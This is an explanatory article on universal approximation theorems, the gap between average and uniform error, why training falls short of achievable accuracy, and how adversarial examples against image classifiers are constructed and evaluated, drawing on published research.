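# Why trained neural networks fail on familiar inputs: adversarial examples, invented structures in scans, and the limits of approximation theorems

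## What do the approximation theorems promise, and what counts as a failure?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer tunes these numbers on examples, such as photographs with their labels, recordings with their transcripts, or scanner measurements with the corresponding images. Since the late 1980s, mathematicians have proved several universal approximation theorems, which show that such networks can come as close as anyone likes to almost any function. Yet networks that score well on tests also give badly wrong outputs on some inputs that look just like their training data. Both can be true because of exactly what the theorems prove and how error is measured.

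### Networks and training

Neural networks are built from neurons. A neuron multiplies each number in a list x by a weight, adds up the products, adds a bias b, and applies a fixed function σ, called the activation function, to the result. In symbols, it computes σ(w·x + b), where w is the list of weights. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by σ(t) = max(t, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

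In a feed-forward network, the neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. The final layer takes weighted sums and adds biases but applies no activation. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers; their number is the depth of the network, and the size of the largest is its width. Once the depth, width and activation are fixed, the weights and biases (together, the parameters) determine which function the network computes. Petersen and Zech (2025) prove in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that the functions ReLU networks can compute are exactly the continuous piecewise linear ones, whose graphs consist of flat pieces that meet without gaps.

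Training means choosing the parameters using a sample of inputs with their correct outputs and a loss function. The loss function measures how far the network's output is from the correct one, often as the squared difference. The average loss over the sample is the training error, which depends only on the parameters once the sample is fixed. Gradient descent lowers this error by repeatedly computing which small change to the parameters would reduce it fastest, then making that change.

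A low training error is of little use by itself, because the correct outputs for the training examples were already known. Engineers want good outputs on new inputs. To reason about these, they assume that the training examples and future ones come from the same random process, called the data distribution. They keep some examples out of training and average the loss over them. This average, the test error, estimates the expected loss on a new example from the same distribution.

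### The universal approximation theorem

By the late 1980s networks like these worked well in many applications, but nobody could say why. In 1989 Hornik, Stinchcombe and White asked whether the successes reflected some deep capability or were "merely flukes, resulting from selective reporting and a fortuitous choice of problems". Four much-cited papers from that year answered the question for broad classes of activation functions, and *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks* (Pinkus, 1999) surveys them. One of the four, Cybenko's *Approximation by superpositions of a sigmoidal function*, covered networks with a single hidden layer and any continuous S-shaped activation. *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* (Hornik, 1991) extended the result to every activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. This still excluded ReLU, which has no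 upper bound.

The final form is due to Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. For a continuous activation σ it runs as follows. Choose any continuous function g of n real variables, any closed and bounded region K of the input space, and any tolerance ε > 0. If σ is not a polynomial, there is a network with one hidden layer,

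f(x) = c₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + c_rσ(w_r·x + b_r),

such that |g(x) − f(x)| < ε at every point x of K. If σ is a polynomial, some choices of g, K and ε admit no such network. Mathematicians put this more briefly: the networks are dense in the continuous functions on compact sets if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. The same paper also covers many activations with jumps. Pinkus later noted that the continuous case was essentially already in work that Schwartz published in 1944, decades before anyone wanted it for this purpose.

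If σ is a polynomial of degree k, each neuron computes a polynomial of degree at most k, and so does any sum of neurons, however many there are, so these networks can't approximate every continuous function. ReLU networks with a single input can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval. For any ε > 0, some connected series of straight segments stays within ε of the function, and a ReLU network with roughly one hidden neuron per corner can represent those segments exactly.

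Other activations need a trick. Take two neurons whose weights differ by a small amount h, subtract one from the other and divide by h:

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h.

This is a small network, and for smooth σ it approaches x·σ′(wx + b) as h shrinks. At w = 0 that is a constant times x. Repeating the step k times gives a constant times xᵏ, and the constant is nonzero for some bias b because σ is not a polynomial. Networks can therefore approximate every power of x, and hence every polynomial. Polynomials can uniformly approximate any continuous function on a closed interval, by a theorem of Weierstrass, so networks can too. Further arguments cover non-smooth activations and inputs of more than one dimension.

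The proof does not build a network the way training does. It assumes the target is known at every point, whereas training has only a finite list of examples. It also divides by a number that approaches zero, so the network's weights grow without limit as the allowed error gets smaller. Leshno and colleagues write that their paper "does not concern learning."

The theorem also doesn't specify r, the number of hidden neurons, but later theorems relate network size to error. In *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*, Nagler (2026) calls the classical theorems qualitative and proves a quantitative one with matching upper and lower bounds. It covers ReLU networks with width of order N, depth of order L and bounded parameters, and targets of smoothness s on the D-dimensional unit cube. (For s = 1, these are functions with values between −1 and 1 and slopes of at most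 1.) For the hardest such target, the smallest achievable maximum error over the cube is of order (N²L² log N)^(−s/D). Halving the error therefore requires multiplying N²L² log N by about 2^(D/s). With s = 1, this factor is 2 for a single input, 1,024 for ten inputs, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image.

Much faster rates are possible for narrower classes of target functions. Mao and Xu (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, discuss classes for which the error falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of parameters, whatever the dimension, and attribute the advantage to the simplicity of the targets. They also show that a parameter count can mean little, because a formula with only three adjustable numbers, built from cosines and rounding down, can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on the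 unit interval. This is possible because a number with enough digits can encode a whole curve. When Mao and Xu count bits of storage instead of parameters, no method beats the order of accuracy that classical methods already achieve.

### Average error and uniform error

A network f approximates a target function g, and the gap between them at an input x is |g(x) − f(x)|. The average error is the expected gap when x comes from the data distribution. The uniform error, or L-infinity error, is the largest gap over all inputs in a region. If the uniform error is small, the average error over that region is also small. But without further assumptions, the average error can be arbitrarily small while the gap at some inputs remains large.

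The universal approximation theorem concerns the uniform error, which is the largest error over the whole cube. Training error and test error are averages, and so are most of the quantities that statisticians can bound. Nagler's paper includes both an approximation theorem that bounds the uniform error and a theorem on learning from n noisy samples that bounds the squared error averaged over the data distribution, which shrinks like n^(−2s/(2s+D)). The second theorem also assumes a network whose training error is close to the minimum, and finding one is a separate problem.

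The difference between average error and uniform error, the largest error at any input, shows up even in very small experiments. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 random samples of the function log(sin(50x) + 2) + sin(5x) on the unit interval, where its values span about three units. The network's average error was 0.0028, but its uniform error was 0.19, nearly seventy times as large. Plotted at ordinary size, the function and the network's output look much the same, and the misses become obvious only under magnification.

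As a simpler example, suppose the inputs are uniformly distributed on the unit interval and the target is zero except for one triangular spike, of height 1 and base width 0.001, at a place the engineer does not know. A network that outputs zero everywhere has an average error equal to the area of the triangle, ½ × 0.001 × 1 = 0.0005, which most engineers would call excellent. Its uniform error, however, is 1, the full height of the spike.

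Training on 1,000 random samples may well produce the network that outputs zero everywhere. Each sample misses the spike with probability 0.999, so all of them miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Every training example then has output zero, and the zero network has zero training error. Testing is a weak safeguard because a fresh test set of 1,000 samples also misses the spike with probability 0.37. In roughly one run out of seven, both sets miss it, and the engineer has a perfect score on both and a network that is wrong by the largest possible amount at the spike's peak.

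The theorem is of no help here, although the target is about as easy as a target can be. If the spike begins at the point a, then

2000·ReLU(x − a) − 4000·ReLU(x − a − 0.0005) + 2000·ReLU(x − a − 0.001)

reproduces it exactly, with three hidden neurons and no error at all. A perfect network exists and is tiny. The samples simply contain no evidence that would single it out from the zero network, or from a network with a spike somewhere else.

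The spike is contrived in the sense that its sides have a slope of 2,000. If the engineer knew in advance that the target's slope never exceeds 10, a spike on the same base could rise no higher than 0.005, and the worst case would be mild. Berner and colleagues concede more generally that knowledge about the target can make uniform accuracy possible. But nobody has such knowledge in a usable form for the map from photographs to labels. It would also have to constrain the network, because an error is a difference between two functions and stays the same size if they are swapped. A flat target and a network with a narrow spurious spike also give an average error of 0.0005 and a uniform error of 1.

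The theorem covers continuous functions, so it does not apply directly to classification, where the label jumps from one value to another. If the target jumps from 0 to 1 across a boundary, any continuous network has an error of at least about ½ somewhere near that boundary. But if there is a gap between the two classes, some continuous function equals 0 on one class and 1 on the other, and the theorem applies to that function. So the errors of trained classifiers cannot be explained by a lack of accurate networks.

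### What the theorem leaves open

Pinkus warned that density "does not imply a good, efficient scheme for approximation", and that there are limits to what a fixed number of neurons can approximate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the result "an expressive baseline" that shows the architecture is not the obstacle. Anyone who wants to rely on a trained network still has to ask how large it must be. The rate theorems give a size for the worst target in a class, but rarely for the target at hand.

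Training also needs enough examples to distinguish a good network from the others that fit the data equally well. In the spike example, 1,000 samples are often too few, and it would take about 4,600 to bring the chance of missing the spike entirely below one per cent. Berner and colleagues prove that, for whole classes of ReLU networks, the number of samples needed for uniform accuracy grows exponentially with the input dimension.

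Gradient descent, which follows the slope of the training error downhill, can also stop at parameters that are far from the best. In their survey *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), DeVore, Hanin and Petrova observe that the flexibility of networks makes the selection of parameters less stable and performance harder to guarantee in advance. In *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI* (2021), Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić construct problems for which a good network exists but no algorithm reliably computes it.

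The last question is whether the network is stable, meaning that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. The network in the theorem is within ε of the target everywhere in the region, so between any two inputs there, its output changes by at most 2ε more than the target does. A trained network has no such guarantee, because it may match the target at every training example and still give any output at all for an input a short distance away.

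### Which errors count

A large uniform error matters here only if the network makes large errors on in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that the process behind the training data could plausibly have produced. Almost all possible 784-pixel images look like television static, and few people care how a classifier labels static. Inputs outside the region K matter even less here, since the theorem does not cover them. The point under the spike's peak is in-distribution because the uniform distribution has the same density everywhere on the interval.

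Researchers have studied three kinds of failure most. Networks trained on samples of simple, fully known functions fall well short of the accuracy that the approximation theorems allow. Image and speech classifiers change their answers when someone deliberately makes a small change to an input, often too small for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Networks that reconstruct medical images from scanner measurements sometimes add realistic structures that the patient does not have, or remove real ones. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, a word also used for invented facts in the text of language models.

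In *Robustness and Accuracy of Deep Learning Algorithms*, Berner and Grohs treat the gap between average and uniform error as central to both adversarial examples and hallucinations in scans. The gap accurately describes both failures, since in each case a network does well on average and very badly on some inputs, but it doesn't fully explain them. A random input lands on the spike only once in a thousand tries, whereas an adversarial example is typically very close to an ordinary photograph. The size of the gap alone doesn't explain why the bad inputs are so close to ordinary ones.

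## Does a trained network reach the accuracy the theorems allow?

Nobody can measure exactly how far an image classifier falls short of the best possible network, because nobody can write down the correct label for every possible photograph. The shortfall is easy to measure when the target is a formula. A researcher evaluates the formula at a thousand points, trains a network on the results, and compares the network with the formula at a million other points. Adcock and Dexter did this in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation* (2020) for a range of targets, dimensions and network sizes. On very smooth targets, their networks were typically accurate to at most four digits, while an older method based on polynomials reliably reached six or seven.

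### Networks against polynomials

The targets were functions of one to eight variables, each between −1 and 1. Adcock and Dexter drew up to about 1,000 points at random, computed the target there without noise, and repeated each experiment on 20 fresh sets of points. They used few samples because in scientific computing a single sample can require a long simulation. The networks were fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. They had ReLU activations and hidden layers of equal width, and the largest had 20 layers of 800 neurons. Adcock and Dexter trained them with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that sets each parameter's step from running averages of past gradients.

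The score was the relative error, which is the root-mean-square difference between the network and the target divided by the root-mean-square size of the target. This is a kind of average error, not a uniform one. A relative error of 10⁻⁴ counts as four digits of accuracy.

The competing method writes the target as a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasing degree, each multiplied by a coefficient. For a smooth target most coefficients are close to zero, but nobody knows beforehand which ones are not. Adcock and Dexter allowed about 3,000 polynomials, so 1,000 samples gave 1,000 equations for about 3,000 unknowns, with infinitely many solutions. A technique called compressed sensing finds the coefficients with the smallest weighted sum of absolute values that still match the samples to within a small tolerance. Minimising this sum pushes most coefficients to zero, and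 the weights penalise high degrees most.

The comparison slightly favored the polynomial method, which ran in double precision (about 16 significant digits), while most of the networks ran in single precision (about seven). The polynomial method's tolerance also came from the target's true coefficients, which a real user would not have.

The stopping rule matters too. Single-precision training ended after 50,000 passes through the data or once the loss fell to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Because the loss is a mean of squares, this corresponds to a typical error of about 7 × 10⁻⁴ on the training points, or three digits. A few double-precision runs continued to a loss of 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, a typical error of 2 × 10⁻⁸. Those runs are better evidence for a ceiling because they also rarely got past four digits on new points, despite their much smaller training error.

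In one dimension the networks did fairly well. The target was log(sin(10Kx) + 2) + sin(Kx), which oscillates faster as K increases. With K = 1, shallow networks failed, but networks with 10 layers of 100 neurons were competitive with the polynomials, and doubling the depth improved accuracy little. With K = 10, both methods became less accurate, and a network with 20 layers of 200 neurons became as accurate as the polynomials at around 700 samples.

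Some of the large networks failed in a way similar to the earlier examples. One with 20 layers of 200 neurons reached the required loss on noiseless data but had a narrow spike near x = 0.2334. With 800 neurons per layer, spikes appeared throughout the interval.

The widest gap appeared on a function of eight variables, exp(−(cos x₁ + … + cos x₈)/64). The networks never got beyond three digits of accuracy, while the polynomials reached nearly eight. ReLU networks can approximate those polynomials as closely as desired, so a network with that accuracy exists. Three digits is also a modest result here, because the function only varies between about 0.88 and 0.93, and a well-chosen constant already has a relative error of about 0.006. But if these runs used single precision, as most did, the stopping rule alone could explain why they ended at three digits. The experiment shows a large practical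 difference between the two procedures as people would normally run them, but it is weaker evidence of a hard limit on training.

The networks were more accurate on the less regular targets. One was another smooth function of eight variables, which depends far more strongly on some variables than on others and whose Legendre coefficients shrink slowly. The polynomials had an error of about 0.02 on this function, and the best networks had about a fifth of that. The last target equals 1 where the sum of the variables is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. In two and four dimensions, the polynomial method did not converge, while the networks approximated the function, but never to more than two digits of accuracy.

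The samples allow little better than that last figure, at least in one dimension. With 1,000 random points between −1 and 1, even guessing the midpoint between the nearest points on either side of the jump misplaces it by about 0.001 on average, which gives a relative error of about 0.03. The shortage of data is enough to explain the result here, whereas on the eight-variable exponential the polynomial method reached nearly eight digits of accuracy with the same kind of sample.

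Berner and colleagues took their curve from the same one-dimensional family, with K = 5. Their network's largest error was 0.19, which a lack of data does not explain. Among 1,000 random samples on the unit interval, the widest gap between neighbours is typically about 0.0075. A straight line across a gap of width h misses a curve by at most h²/8 times the curve's largest second derivative, which here is about 2,500. Joining the samples with straight lines would therefore give an error of at most about 0.02 between them, roughly a tenth of the network's largest error. A ReLU network with about a thousand hidden neurons can represent those lines exactly, but training found a less accurate network.

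### Why training stops short

Training can fall short of the achievable accuracy even on the straight line y = x. A network with one hidden neuron and the S-shaped activation tanh computes w₁·tanh(w₂x). For small t, tanh(t) is close to t − t³/3, so when w₁w₂ = 1 the output differs from x by about w₂²x³/3. This error approaches zero as w₂ shrinks and w₁ grows to keep their product at 1. *DeePoly* (2025) reports that Adam reached a mean absolute error of 0.016 on this task. L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive gradients, reached 0.00034, and extra neurons and layers hardly improved on that.

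The good parameters lie on the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and the further out they are, the more a small change in one of them can affect the output. At w₁ = 10,000, changing w₂ by 0.000001 changes the output's slope by 1%.

The choice of optimiser also affects whether training reaches the required loss. On the K = 1 target with 750 samples, Adcock and Dexter found that none of 20 runs with plain stochastic gradient descent did so in 50,000 passes, while all 20 runs with Adam did so in under 14,000.

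Initialisation, the random choice of starting parameters, has a separate effect. Adcock and Dexter found that a large initial spread could make training fail or converge slowly, so they used small random values with a variance of 0.01. But this choice made the target with a jump harder to approximate. The network ReLU(x/ε) − ReLU(x/ε − 1) climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance ε, so it can approximate the jump as closely as desired if ε is small enough, but it needs a weight of size 1/ε. Training started near zero and took ever smaller steps, and the weights never grew that large. Since every network used the same random seed, the study also doesn't show how much the results would vary with different starting values.

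Switching from single to double precision seems to improve accuracy by about one digit. *DeePoly* found a tenfold improvement on y = x. *Comparison of neural and spline representations for physics-informed learning* (2026) found the same on the Poisson equation, a standard equation of physics, while going from 32 to 64 neurons per layer helped little. In Adcock and Dexter's runs, double precision improved some networks and made a 20-layer one worse. Double precision stores nine more digits than single precision, so if it adds only one digit of accuracy, rounding can't be the main obstacle.

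The remaining cause is spectral bias, the tendency of gradient descent to learn slow variations of a target long before fast ones. *Spectral methods* (2026) reports that two groups discovered it at about the same time. One group tracked the strength of each frequency in the output of ReLU networks during training by computing the networks' Fourier coefficients. These coefficients matched the target's in order, from low frequencies to high.

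The standard explanation takes a few lines of mathematics. Let r be the list of the network's errors at the training points, and let J be the matrix that records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. Under gradient descent on the squared error with very small steps, r changes according to

dr/dt = −JJᵀr,

up to a constant factor. In very wide networks JJᵀ stays almost fixed during training. The error then splits into independent patterns, the eigenvectors of JJᵀ, and a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks like e^(−λt). Slowly varying patterns tend to have large eigenvalues and rapidly varying ones small eigenvalues. If one eigenvalue is a thousand times smaller than another, its pattern takes a thousand times as long to fade. *Blockwise Stabilized Adaptive Cubic Regularization with Subsolvers via Recurrence* (2026) accordingly describes high frequencies as lagging by orders of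 magnitude under the usual optimisers.

This bias can cause errors even on the eight-variable exponential, which hardly oscillates, because the error left after a first rough fit is typically a high-frequency function whether or not the target is. Engineers who want eight digits of accuracy need the network to fit this remaining error, which gradient descent learns last. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the remaining error often stays significant after the loss has levelled off. The same paper says that ReLU weakens the bias, since every neuron can add a kink. It also attributes part of deep networks' success on natural data to the bias, since most of the signal in such data is in low frequencies.

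### What better training has achieved

If unequal eigenvalues cause the delay, an optimiser that cancels their effect should remove it. Best McKay, Wetton and colleagues tested this in *Error whitening* (2026) using the Gauss–Newton method, which treats the network as linear in its parameters for one step and solves for the parameter change that best reduces the error. For a squared loss and a network with enough parameters, the equation above becomes dr/dt = −r, so every pattern in the error shrinks at the same rate.

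One experiment compared optimisers by training the same network on the sum of a slow and a fast wave in two dimensions. Across ten random seeds, Gauss–Newton reached a final error orders of magnitude lower than Adam, Muon (another recent optimiser) or Newton's method, although Adam and Muon ran for more iterations. Because only the optimiser and its settings changed, this is the clearest evidence here that the optimiser contributes to the error.

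Plain Gauss–Newton requires a matrix with one row and one column per network parameter, so a million parameters mean a trillion entries. Best McKay and colleagues used a compressed approximation and concede that it does not scale to the largest networks. Second-order methods, which use curvature as well as slope, have become popular for the smaller networks common in scientific computing. *Global Convergence of Second-Order Methods for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) cites eight recent practical works in which second-order methods outperform first-order ones, and gives a convergence theory for networks that learn to solve certain linear differential equations.

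A different approach is to train several networks in turn. Wang and Lai (2023), in *Multi-stage Neural Networks*, observed that ordinary networks are hard to train to errors below about 10⁻⁵, however large they are and however long they train. They train a first network, compute its error, and scale that error up to ordinary size. A second network then learns the scaled error, with its inputs stretched so that rapid oscillations become slower. Adding the second network's output, scaled back down, to the first's gives a better fit, and the process can repeat. *Spectrum-Informed Multistage Neural Networks* (2024) reports that for one-dimensional regression this approach reaches errors of about 10⁻¹⁶, the limit of double precision.

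*HiPreNets* (2025) combines the two ideas by training four small networks in sequence with a second-order method. On a benchmark formula, the sequence had a lower root-mean-square error than a single wider network with 573 parameters, whose error was 6.9 × 10⁻⁶, but the training set had a million samples. These methods show that training can achieve more than four digits of accuracy. They have not demonstrated this on eight variables with a thousand samples, where Adcock and Dexter found the largest gap.

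Changing the architecture also helps with high frequencies. In *Overcoming Spectral Bias via Cross-Attention*, Feng, Tang and colleagues (2025) feed the network a bank of waves of many frequencies and let it learn a weight for each. High frequencies then converge faster than in comparison networks with the same bank. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn the activation functions themselves, have more even eigenvalues and so a weaker spectral bias. According to *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), this comes with sharper loss landscapes, which can destabilise training.

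### A training procedure with a guarantee

These results are all empirical. Adcock and Dexter also proved what they call a practical existence theorem. The classical theorems establish only that a good network exists, while this one also establishes that there is a training procedure that finds it from a stated number of random samples.

The proof builds a network that copies the polynomial method. Adcock, Brugiapaglia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning smooth functions in high dimensions*, a survey of the theory, set out the steps for tanh networks:

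1. A small network can approximate squaring, and the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4 turns squaring into multiplication. A tree of such multiplications handles longer products.
2. Every Legendre polynomial is a product of simple linear factors, so a network can compute all the candidate polynomials to any accuracy. The designer sets these hidden layers by hand and then freezes them.
3. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the polynomials. Its weights are the unknown coefficients, and they are all that training adjusts. The loss is the root-mean-square error on the samples plus a penalty, the same weighted sum of absolute values as in compressed sensing.
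4. Because the hidden layers reproduce the polynomials almost exactly, the recovery proof for compressed sensing still holds with slightly altered numbers.

The output depends linearly on the trained weights, so the training problem is convex. An optimiser therefore can't get stuck in a local minimum above the global one, and most of the difficulties described above disappear.

The guarantee covers analytic functions, which are smooth enough to extend to complex inputs. With m samples in d dimensions, the uniform error is at most C·exp(−γs^(1/d)), where s is of order √m up to logarithmic factors and the constants C and γ depend on the target and the dimension. This is consistent with the result of Berner and colleagues that uniform accuracy can require exponentially many samples, because their targets can be any ReLU network of a given size. They point out that someone who knows the target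 is close to a polynomial can fit the polynomial and then write it as a network, but that this is very different from deep learning in practice.

Exponential convergence can still be slow in eight dimensions, because doubling the exponent requires making s 2⁸ (256) times as large, and hence taking about 65,000 times as many samples.

The network with the guarantee is less flexible than an ordinary one because its hidden layers compute polynomials, so it works only where polynomials do. It would be useless on the target with a jump, where ordinary networks had some success. There is also no reason to use it on smooth targets, because Adcock and colleagues say it has no advantage over running the polynomial method itself. They present the construction as a contribution to theory.

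Later versions cover more cases. The survey includes one for functions of infinitely many variables whose influence dies off along the sequence. A number p between 0 and 1 describes how fast it dies off, with smaller p meaning faster. With m samples, the root-mean-square error falls like m^(1/2 − 1/p), up to logarithmic factors, and no method can achieve a better rate. For p = ½, ten times as many samples cut the error about thirtyfold. The theorem bounds the network's width only by a constant times m^(3 + log₂ m), which for 1,000 samples is about 10³⁹ neurons. Deleting the unimportant neurons after training reduces the width to the order of m², but the full network has to be trained first.

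*Reconstruction of frequency-localized functions from pointwise samples* (2025) replaces the polynomials with Slepian functions, which suit targets confined to a band of frequencies, and gives explicit bounds on width, depth and sample size. This extends the guarantee to another class of targets but still ties the network to a fixed set of functions.

When every layer is trained, the theory is much further behind practice. Adcock and colleagues note that the usual statistical arguments give errors that shrink no faster than m^(−1/2), so ten times the data cuts the error only about threefold. *A short tour of operator learning theory* (2026) reviews guarantees for deep ReLU networks that learn maps from functions to functions. These guarantees hold for any network that minimises the training loss over the whole class, but don't cover how to find one. For uniform error, *Theory-to-Practice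 Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) proves that some gap is unavoidable whatever the training method.

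## How can an invisible change make an image classifier wrong?

No formula gives the correct label for every image, so nobody can map an image classifier's errors as Adcock and Dexter mapped those of their networks. But anyone who has the classifier can take a photograph it labels correctly and search for a slightly altered version that it labels wrongly. For ordinary networks this search nearly always succeeds, and often a person can't tell the altered version from the original.

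### The attack as an optimisation problem

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. A classifier f computes a score for every class and outputs the class with the highest score. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier output a chosen wrong class l for an image x:

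minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = l,

where ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary length of the list δ, and every entry of x + δ must stay between 0 (black) and 1 (full brightness). Solving this exactly is hard, so they ran the L-BFGS optimiser on a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for class l.

The search worked for every network and image tested. In the published examples for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 levels that digital images usually store per colour.

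Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes a limit ε and looks for the change within that limit that raises the loss L most:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i,

where y is the correct class. The limit applies to the largest change in any single number, which is the L-infinity norm of δ. (The uniform error applies the same norm to a network's errors, not to the pixels of one image.) A common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight brightness levels.

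Papers differ on what counts as fooling the network. The network may have to give the altered image a label that differs from the one it gave the original, a label that is wrong for the original, or a label that is wrong for the altered image itself. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* that these three definitions are nearly equivalent when the classifier is accurate and the change is too small to alter what the image shows.

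Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly under every allowed change. It lies between average and uniform measures of error because it takes the worst case within a small box around each photograph, then averages over photographs. Nobody can check every point in the box, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still labels correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might fool the network on more images.

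### How small changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the effect needs nothing more exotic than a weighted sum with many terms. Take a linear classifier with score w·x + b, which chooses one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. A change δ moves the score by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_nδ_n.

If no entry of δ may exceed ε in size, the score increases most when each δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. Every term wᵢδᵢ is then positive, and the score increases by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs.

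With n = 150,528, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 1/255, the score moves by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds between the two classes, as in logistic regression, subtracting 5.9 lowers the classifier's confidence in the right class from 95% to about 5%, although no number in the image has changed by more than one brightness level.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each δᵢ is set to +1/255 or −1/255 at random, most of the terms cancel. A sum of n random signs is typically about √n in size, here 388, so the score moves by about 388 × 0.01 / 255 = 0.015, enough to lower a confidence of 95% to 94.9%. The worst case is larger than the random case by a factor of n/√n = √n. A classifier can therefore classify photographs with camera noise correctly and still be very sensitive to one particular pattern of the same strength.

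Szegedy and colleagues had already compared such changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel handwritten digits. The changes found by their search had a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 and caused every digit to be misclassified. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% were still classified correctly. The linear argument predicts that noise must be √n times as large as the searched-for changes to move the scores as far. Here √n is 28, which gives a size of about 1.7, the right order of magnitude.

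Even if the weights shrink from 0.01 in proportion to 1/√n as images grow, so that random noise has the same effect at every resolution, the worst-case effect still grows like √n. Larger images should therefore be easier to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this by shrinking the same high-resolution images to several sizes, which changes the number of pixels but not the content. Across a range of architectures, the distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Forcing a particular wrong class took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong class, and this gap also narrowed at higher resolutions. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks, and several other explanations compete with the linear one.

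### One gradient step

A deep network is not linear, but a ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and within a piece the calculation above applies exactly. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss rises as each number in the image rises. It takes over the role of w. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in what they called the fast gradient sign method:

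x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL).

Backpropagation, the method used to train the network, also computes this gradient. The attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the parameters to lower it.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the method is exact. A change of 0.25 per pixel raised the error of logistic regression in telling MNIST 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Such a change is visible, but the digits remain easy to read because their pixels are nearly all black or white. On all ten digits, a deep network built from linear pieces misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. In one demonstration on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a change of about one brightness level changed the classifier GoogLeNet's answer.

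Goodfellow and colleagues also related this to the approximation theorems. A linear classifier cannot resist small changes to its input, because its output cannot stay constant around each training image and still differ between images. By the universal approximation theorem, some network with a hidden layer can do both, but ordinary training doesn't require the network to do so.

The linear explanation is only approximately right for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the linear pieces of networks exactly along straight lines through the input space. An image and its altered version usually lay on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more pieces than a line in a random direction did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That conclusion seems too strong if the explanation is only meant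 to show why small changes can add up, but the finding does mean that a single straight step will often fail to fool the network.

### Searching harder

If the network bends along the way, the attacker can recompute the gradient after each short step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard attack, under the name projected gradient descent. It starts at a random point in the box of allowed images and repeats

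x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α·sign(∇ₓL(x_t))).

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any number that has left the box back to its nearest edge.

On a two-class linear classifier, the first full-sized step is already optimal, so the benefit of repeating the step also roughly measures how far a network is from linear. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked the image classifier ResNet-50 with changes of up to 16/255. One step fooled it on 49.2% of the images, and ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

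An iterated search could get stuck on a poor local maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The searches ended roughly as far apart as random points in the box, but with very similar losses. So the box around one image contains many different versions that the classifier gets wrong, and it hardly matters where the search begins. Mądry's group conjectured that no other attack based on gradients would do much better.

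This holds only if the gradients are informative. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies two ways the standard attack fails. First, its fixed step size may not suit every network. Second, its usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct class. When p is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its answers, so a network can look robust merely because it is overconfident.

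Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- projected gradient descent on the usual loss, with a step size that halves when progress stalls;
- the same search on a loss built from ratios of score differences, which rescaling cannot affect;
- an attack that looks for the smallest successful change instead of the highest loss within a limit;
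- a random search that uses only the network's output scores and no gradients.

The variety of attacks matters because a single attack can miss a network's weaknesses. One network in the tests classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. The first attack reduced this only to 79.7%, but the full ensemble reduced it to 40.2%.

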